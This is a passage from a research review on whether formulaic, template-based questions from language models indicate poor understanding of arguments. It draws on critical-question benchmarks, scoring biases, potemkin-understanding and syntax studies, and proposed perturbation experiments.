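The reasoning is sensible because a weakness that the Questioner keeps returning to, even when the prompt changes, is probably central to the argument. The Judge then keeps only one of the repeated questions, so the final three can still cover different points. Because this repetition concerns a single text, it doesn't show that a frame used on thirty different texts is a good one, but it does show that repetition can be evidence about quality.

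A later system with the same two-part design, the writing tutor in *Thinking Is Not Writing*, gives the opposite instruction. Its judge ranks "non-redundancy" fourth among six criteria, after relevance to a weakness in the essay, whether the student could answer without research, and suitable scope. The tutor asks one question at a time in a continuing conversation, which is a reason to avoid repetition that didn't apply to the shared task.

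#### Choosing from the pool

The team then compared three ways of picking three questions from a pool of eight:

| Who chose | Useful |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 55.9% |
| Gemma 2 as the Judge | 59.3% |
| Perfect choice, using the labels | 93.5% |

The pool almost always contained enough Useful questions, but the Judge gained only 3.4 of the 37.6 points available. If all eight candidates had been copies of one question, even a perfect judge would have done no better than random choice. So variety among the candidates raises the best possible score, but it only helps a system that can tell good questions from bad ones.

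The 93.5% is less impressive than it sounds. If each candidate had an independent 55.9% chance of being Useful, a perfect choice from eight would score about 97%, so the figure reveals little about the Questioner beyond its average. It is probably also too high, because the perfect choices were based on the automatic labels and would have benefited from errors in them.

Language models seem to be poor at this kind of judgement. When Calvo Figueras and Agerri asked models to label questions directly, without reference questions, kappa never rose above 0.1, which is hardly better than chance. Prometheus 2, a model trained specifically for evaluation, labelled 25% of the questions Useful when they were Invalid. When a question was based on a misreading of the text, it often accepted the misreading.

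Kanadan and colleagues used a small trained classifier to choose from the combined questions of two models. They report a test score of 0.57, compared with 0.49 for one model without the classifier. But the organisers had labelled unmatched questions by hand only for the run with the classifier. On the automatic score, which was calculated the same way for both runs, the figures are 0.52 and 0.49, a difference of three questions out of 102.

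More variety from random sampling didn't help the winning team. When it changed the temperature from its default, performance generally got worse.

### Questions that match no reference

Automatic scoring can undervalue original questions, because they may match no reference. The similarity software compares the meaning of a new question, *N*, with that of every reference question, *R*<sub>*j*</sub>, for the same text:

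$$\text{label}(N) = \begin{cases} \text{label of the closest } R_j & \text{if } \max_j \cos(R_j, N) > 0.65 \\ \text{no match} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The benchmark gives a question with no match no credit, and its public ranking, HiTZ's *Critical Questions Generation Leaderboard*, treats it as Invalid.

An original question can score zero in two ways. For example, a model given the text about capitalism and its "sufficient surpluses" might ask whether surpluses had really fallen or investors had just come to expect more. If the question's similarity to the closest reference is 0.64, it scores zero. If the similarity is 0.66 but the closest reference is the Unhelpful question about the meaning of "the developed world", it also scores zero, because it wrongly gets that reference's label.

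In the shared task, ELLIS Alicante came sixth on the automatic score, at 50.0, because about 28% of its questions matched none of the reference questions. The organisers then read those questions and judged 18 of roughly 29 to be Useful, which moved the team to first place. COGNAC, whose best run used reference questions from similar texts, gained only one question from this check, and Webis gained five out of twelve.

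Calvo Figueras and Agerri reduced the problem by adding the shared task's hand-labelled questions to the references. There are 1,530 of these in the published version (1,326 in the preprint), which brings the average to about 69 references per text. Similarity software still could not match 4% to 16% of each model's questions. The share was 6% and 7% for the two Qwen models and 16% for both DeepSeek models. It was lowest, at 4%, for Llama-3-70B, which also wrote many of the original reference questions.

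When similarity software did the matching, models with more varied wording tended to have more unmatched questions, with a rank correlation of 0.59, just short of the usual threshold for significance. When Claude did the matching, the correlation was −0.22. This suggests that the software puts varied wording at a greater disadvantage than a language model does, which may be why only the software gives a negative correlation between usefulness and diversity. The DeepSeek models complicate this interpretation because the smaller one often added reasons to its questions against instructions, and the extra text could also have prevented matches.

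Correcting for unmatched questions changes some of the gaps between models. Scored by similarity, the larger Qwen model beats GPT-4o by 5.4 points, but the lead is about 2 points among matched questions alone. The smaller figure assumes that unmatched questions are Useful as often as matched ones. That is probably too generous, because Calvo Figueras and Agerri checked some unmatched questions by hand before adding references, and most were not Useful.

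In the shared task, the negative correlation between diversity and score weakened only slightly, from −0.43 to −0.37, after the organisers hand-labelled the questions that automatic scoring had left unmatched. Unfair scoring of original questions therefore doesn't explain most of the correlation, although the organisers labelled only the unmatched questions and left any wrong matches in place.

A model can score questions without references. *IntelliAsk* (2026) uses expert ratings of questions about research papers to train a scoring model. The model gives a new question up to one point each for effort, evidence and grounding, and its scores agree closely with human judgement. A scorer like this could credit a question that nobody had thought of before. For critical questions, researchers would first have to collect similar ratings, then check that the scorer didn't simply give higher scores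 to familiar wording.

However, a question that differs from everyone else's isn't necessarily better. In the experiment on public debates in *Argument Collapse*, 82% of Gemini's main arguments were unique when it was prompted for variety, a higher share than for people. Yet a typical set of Gemini's arguments covered only 55% of the groups of arguments that people had made. Across the five models, 47.6% to 60.3% of the main arguments written with this prompt substantially overlapped with something a person had said. The rest may include good points that everyone had missed and points that people left out because they were weak, and a diversity score can't distinguish between them.

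## Whether formulaic output shows a lack of understanding

"Understanding" is hard to define in general, but for critical questions it can be defined in a testable way. A model that understands an argument should identify the claim the argument depends on, get the speaker's stance right, and generate a different question when the argument's weak point changes.

Diversity scores don't directly measure understanding, because they compare a model's questions with each other and not with the texts. If you shuffled the questions so that nearly all were paired with the wrong text, their n-gram diversity would hardly change. Input dependence is a closer measure, but a question can be specific to a text and still reflect a misreading of it.

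### Better and worse claims in the same template

The speaker in the benchmark's capitalism text says that someone called Claire is right, then argues that there weren't sufficient surpluses. A model could ask "What evidence supports the claim that Claire is right?" or "What evidence supports the claim that there weren't sufficient surpluses?" Both questions use the same template and a claim from the text, but the argument depends on the claim about surpluses and hardly at all on the one about Claire.

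Calvo Figueras and Agerri noticed that Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose better claims for its evidence template than the smaller Qwen model did, and that more of Claude's questions were labelled Useful.

The two Qwen models make a better comparison because they used the same templates about equally often and had almost the same diversity scores, but more of the larger model's questions were Useful. About half of each model's questions used the templates, so if the rest were equally good, the gap among templated questions would be about twice the overall gap.

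This estimate is rough, since the other questions may have differed too. Calvo Figueras and Agerri don't score the slots separately, though doing so would be a small job because one run has only about 50 templated questions. For each question, a reader could check whether the text contains the claim, whether the speaker endorses it, and whether the conclusion would be weaker if the claim were false.

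### Misread speakers and missing details

Some of the clearest comprehension failures come from the 2025 shared task. Calvo Figueras and colleagues examined the six test texts on which the teams' systems scored lowest. In one, Holt, the moderator of a presidential debate, tells Donald Trump that Trump lied for years. Many systems took Holt's side and wrote questions for Trump, when the task was to question what Holt had said. Systems often made the same mistake with another of Holt's turns. In a text about housing loans and laws that protect borrowers, they often lost track of which side the speaker was on.

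In another text, Hillary Clinton says she didn't support a trade agreement once its terms were known. Her short answer never names the agreement, and many systems made up the missing information. Two texts from the airline discussion include the earlier message the writer was answering, and some systems asked about the wrong message. The remaining text, Clinton's emotional closing speech, had no very clear main points.

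Some of these errors were partly due to the input. The organisers accept that the dataset could separate the messages better, and a person who saw only Clinton's short answer wouldn't know which agreement she meant either, though a careful reader would ask. A model that took Holt's side might also have interpreted his words correctly but misunderstood the task as helping him press Trump.

A diversity score wouldn't reveal any of these errors, because a system could score high by writing three very differently worded questions that all press Trump. "What evidence does Holt provide to support the claim that Trump lied?" follows one of the Qwen templates but gets the roles right. That template has a slot for the speaker, which makes a mix-up easier to spot.

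One team, Nompt, tried to avoid the problem by designing its system to remove the speaker's name and extract the main points before writing any questions. None of its questions about Holt's two turns took his side, but Nompt still came last for usefulness, so getting the stance right isn't enough to make questions useful.

The organisers don't count these errors, and they chose the hardest texts, so their analysis can't show how common misreadings are. It also doesn't compare the errors of repetitive and varied systems, so it can't establish whether formulaic output reflects a lack of understanding.

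### Answering from the pattern of a sentence

Some evidence suggests that models can respond to the form of a text instead of its meaning. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) open *Learning the Wrong Lessons* with the example of a model that correctly answers "France" when asked where Paris is located, but also answers "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", nonsense with a similar grammatical pattern. If this were common, a model might ask for evidence whenever a text merely looked like a debate.

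The researchers fine-tuned OLMo-2 models on 21,606 examples built from Wikipedia facts. Each type of fact, such as a place's country or a work's genre, had its own sequence of parts of speech. They then changed the words, the sequence or both. The table shows how often the largest instruction-tuned model, with 13 billion parameters, gave the expected answer.

| Change to the sentence | Usual pattern for that type of fact | Pattern from another type of fact |
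|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | 40% |
| Synonyms | 93% | 42% |
| Antonyms | 93% | 56% |
| Random words with the same parts of speech | 13% | 24% |
| Rephrased | 84% | 50% |

Replacing words with their opposites while keeping the usual pattern made almost no difference to accuracy, but using a pattern from another type of fact cut accuracy by more than half. Shaib and colleagues conclude that syntax can override meaning.

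The study's design weakens that conclusion. To avoid giving hints, the researchers wrote every sentence as a neutral statement that two things are related, saying, for example, that one "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with" the other. This wording doesn't indicate whether the answer should be a country or a genre. The only clues were the subject's name and the sentence pattern, so the model learned to use those. A model that ignores the meaning of uninformative words isn't necessarily bad at using meaning.

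The results for nonsense sentences also don't fit the opening example. The three instruction-tuned models gave the expected answer only 13% to 24% of the time when random words filled the usual pattern.

The researchers also tested finished models on existing tasks, including judging whether tweets were positive or negative. When the instructions contained synonyms, GPT-4o's accuracy was 69% for familiar patterns and 36% for unfamiliar ones. OLMo-2-7B scored 85% and 48%, and Llama 4 Maverick scored 33% on both.

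But the researchers didn't know which patterns each model had seen with which items. They counted a pattern as familiar for an item if the model answered the original wording correctly, and as unfamiliar if it didn't. A model that fails a prompt will often fail a near-copy of it, whatever the reason, so some of the gap comes from how they sorted the prompts. Shaib and colleagues call the GPT-4o and Llama 4 results speculative because they couldn't confirm that those models had trained on the data. They also didn't test reasoning models.

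The study offers a possible mechanism for question templates but no direct evidence, because it changes patterns in the input and question templates are patterns in the output. To connect the two, researchers would have to show that the models most easily misled by sentence patterns also reuse question templates the most.

### Correct definitions and wrong examples

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) also examined whether a model can give a polished general answer without being able to apply it. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, they call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages that supposedly hid poverty behind painted fronts. In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, failed to complete a poem that used it, and then recognised that its own line didn't rhyme.

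The researchers tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. The researchers then checked whether a model that had defined a concept could recognise examples, write new ones and edit existing ones. The table gives the error rates for three of the models and the average for all seven.

| Model | Recognising examples | Writing examples | Editing examples |
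|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 25% | 23% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 27% | 38% | 35% |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 33% | 62% | 52% |
| All seven | 28% | 40% | 40% |

The paper reports a 55% error rate for recognising examples because it doubles the raw rate, so that guessing would score 100%. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, halves all three columns of results, objecting that the doubling inflates them. But according to the note under the paper's table, the researchers doubled only the figures for recognising examples, so the post's 20% for writing and editing is probably too low.

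The post's other objections are stronger. Mancoridis and colleagues assume that a person who can define a concept understands it, but students often memorise definitions they can't use. The paper also has no human baseline, so it can't show how unusual these error rates are. The post's author still doubts that people would do as badly as the models.

Mancoridis and colleagues partly anticipate these objections. They show examples of errors that, in their view, no person who understood the concept would make. They also required models to define the concept and classify several examples correctly before counting them as likely to understand it. Models that met this requirement did only modestly better on later questions. However, the standard for success was apparently ten further correct answers in a row, and someone who is right 90% of the time would have only a 35% chance of meeting it.

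A question template is a little like a memorised definition. "What evidence supports the claim that …?" is a sound general question, and the difficult part is applying it to a particular argument. The study is therefore a good reason not to give a model much credit for using a template, but it is no reason to mark the model down for using one.

Two of the models, GPT-4o and Claude, were also in the critical-question benchmark, where GPT-4o's questions were the most varied by n-gram diversity and Claude's were among the most repetitive. Claude made fewer errors than GPT-4o on all three tasks, although the differences are small enough that they could be due to chance. When the researchers had models judge their own examples in a separate call, Claude contradicted itself about 31% of the time and GPT-4o about 32%. Claude's questions were therefore more formulaic than GPT-4o's, but its results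 showed no sign of weaker understanding. The high error rates for Qwen2-VL, an older relative of the benchmark's Qwen models, do fit the inference that formulaic output reflects a lack of understanding.

### Moving the weak point

A better test would change what is wrong with an argument while keeping its topic and most of its wording. Here is an invented pair:

| Weak point | Text |
|---|---|
| Missing evidence | We should make our buses free. Milford, a town much like ours, did it last year, and traffic there must have fallen by a fifth. |
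| False analogy | We should make our buses free. Milford, a city ten times our size, did it last year, and official counts show that traffic there fell by a fifth. |

"What evidence supports the claim that traffic fell in Milford?" is a good question about the argument with missing evidence but a poor one about the false analogy, because the speaker there has already cited the official counts. A better question about the analogy is whether a small town could expect the same result as a large city.

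Researchers would give a model many such pairs, one text per call, and have people record which weakness each question targets. The main result would be

$$\Delta = P(\text{asks about the comparison} \mid \text{false analogy}) - P(\text{asks about the comparison} \mid \text{missing evidence})$$

If a model asks about the comparison for 80% of the false analogies and 15% of the arguments with missing evidence, Δ is 65 percentage points. If the figures are 10% and 8%, the model has barely responded to the change. With 100 pairs and one question per text, the standard error would be at most about 7 points.

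People would have to judge the target and not the wording, because a model can follow the weak point without changing its frame. "What evidence supports the claim that free buses would work the same way in a town our size?" uses the template but addresses the analogy. The four possible results have different implications:

| Frame | Target | What it would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | Stays on the traffic figures | The model asks for evidence out of habit |
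| Stays the same | Moves to the comparison | The wording is formulaic, but the model follows the argument |
| Changes | Moves to the comparison | The model follows the argument and adapts its wording |
| Changes | Stays on the traffic figures | The variety is only in the wording |

Testing one model would show whether that model follows arguments, but researchers would need to compare many models to learn whether repetition predicts failure. Suppose ten models have a low Δ, meaning they don't follow the argument, and ten have a high one. If eight of the low group and two of the high group rely on templates, repetition is four times as common among models that don't follow the argument, so it is useful evidence of failure. If the numbers are five and four, the ratio is only 1.25 and the evidence is weak.

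#### Controls

Some edits should leave the weak point unchanged, such as replacing "did it last year" with "introduced this last year". If the target moves just as often after these edits, the model is reacting to small changes in general. A model could also learn to ask about comparisons whenever a text mentions a difference, so some texts should include an irrelevant difference, such as Milford's buses being red.

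Greedy decoding (temperature 0) can hide a real change in the probabilities of a model's questions. If there are two possible questions, and the false analogy raises the probability of the one about the comparison from 10% to 45%, the other question is still more likely. At temperature 0, the output will therefore be the request for evidence with or without the analogy. Sampling perhaps 20 questions per text at temperature 1 would reveal the change. A separate run at the default settings would show what users get.

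The benchmark's instructions could also hide a response, because they discourage new concepts and explanations, which makes questions about analogies harder to write. Researchers should repeat the test with a short, neutral prompt. They should also ask the model, in a separate call, which part of the argument is weakest. If it identifies the analogy but still writes a question about evidence, it has noticed the problem and chosen a poor question.

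Fact-checkers should work through the same pairs to provide a human baseline, because people may not respond perfectly to every change. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) reports that models don't react as people do to small rewordings that change the meaning.

### Similar experiments on research papers

No published study seems to have run this experiment on critical questions. The closest is on automatic peer review. In *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, Dycke and Gurevych (2025) made small edits to 133 papers on AI and language processing. Some edits made the reasoning unsound, for example by turning a correlation into a causal claim or weakening a result while leaving the conclusion unchanged. Others were harmless, such as switching between American and British spelling or moving the tables.

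Twelve automatic reviewers, mostly language models with different prompts, then reviewed the original and edited papers. The researchers measured how much each review discussed the soundness of the research, how positive it was, and what score it gave. For every reviewer, the effects of broken reasoning and harmless edits did not differ significantly on any of the three measures.

Dycke and Gurevych tested whether their measures could detect a good reviewer by adding a comment about the planted flaw to existing reviews and lowering the scores. The average effect for these altered reviews was 1.70 standard deviations of the normal variation after harmless edits, compared with at most 0.13 for any real system.

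The reviews were far from repetitive. After harmless edits to spelling and layout, only 27% to 57% of the points raised in either review appeared in both, even though the prompted models ran at temperature 0. Yet the reviewers showed no measurable response to faulty logic. This is good evidence that a model can produce varied output despite poor comprehension.

These measures are indirect, though, and might miss a reviewer that replaced one criticism of the methods with a comment on the planted flaw. *ProReviewer* (2026) instead counts how often reviews mention the flaw, using 115 of the altered papers. Its own system, built on a model with 8 billion parameters, mentioned the flaw 27% of the time, compared with 21% for the best of the other systems, which used a model with 397 billion. Some of the flaws missing from its final reviews were in the system's notes. The direct question in the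 bus experiment would help detect such failures.

Newer models do much better when they can compare the sound and flawed versions side by side. In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) took descriptions of experiments from published machine-learning papers and planted a flaw in each, typically by changing about 2% of the text. A model had to choose the sounder design twice, with the order reversed the second time. Guessing would get both right 25% of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Opus 5 got both right 78% to 79% of the time, and the older Opus 4.6 did so 43% of the time.

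Fable 5 declined to answer 7.8% of the pairs, and its score uses Opus 5's answers for those. Counting those pairs as errors would lower its score to 73.5%. However, human checks suggest that only about 86% of the pairs are valid. A perfect judge that guessed on the rest would score about 90%, so the best models are closer to the practical maximum than they look.

The models' mistakes are still relevant to formulaic questioning because they suggest that models can mistake familiar form for quality. Models sometimes preferred the flawed design because it was more specific or closer to common practice. The task is also easier than critical questioning in one respect, because the model can look for the flaw where the two versions differ. In the bus experiment, a model would see only one version and have to find the weak point itself.

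### More capable models are not clearly less formulaic

If formulaic writing were a reliable sign of weak understanding, more capable models should generally repeat themselves less. The 2026 results from *SlopBench*, which scores how often a model starts its answers to one task in the same way, don't show this. Among Anthropic's models, repetition rises with each step up the company's range:

| Model | Score for repeated openings |
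|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 45.9 |
| Sonnet 5 | 57.5 |
| Opus 4.8 | 63.5 |
| Fable 5 | 65.8 |

Four models would line up in this order by chance about 4% of the time. OpenAI's results are similar, with 56.3 for GPT-5.4 Mini and 68.4 to 72.3 for three newer GPT-5.6 models.

Fable 5 has the fifth-highest repetition score of the 18 models, yet it was one of the two best at spotting flawed experiments in *Tampered ML*. Ebadian and colleagues class Haiku 4.5, the least repetitive of the four Anthropic models, among the weaker models. Writing a work email and judging an experiment are different tasks, but Fable 5 is at least one model that writes repetitive openings and is also good at finding faulty reasoning.

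Some repeated openings are appropriate, such as greeting the person named in the prompt. When Roongta and colleagues removed greetings and headings, every score fell by 1.2 to 8.7 points, too little to close the 20-point gap between Haiku and Fable.

Scores vary much more between developers than within either Anthropic or OpenAI, with no obvious pattern across developers. A company's training methods and default settings may therefore matter more than capability. A model that repeats its openings within one task might still vary them between tasks. In the overall ranking, which combines openings with other features, only Mistral Large's last place is statistically certain.

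Training one model to understand arguments better would test the effect of understanding without the differences between models from different developers. Ryu, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs*, trained models to reconstruct arguments by spelling out their inferences. These models did better on seven critical-thinking tasks than models without the training. If understanding makes questions more varied, the trained models should also use fewer templates. Any fine-tuning can change the wording a model uses most often, so the comparison would need a second copy of the model, trained on the same number of examples of something else.
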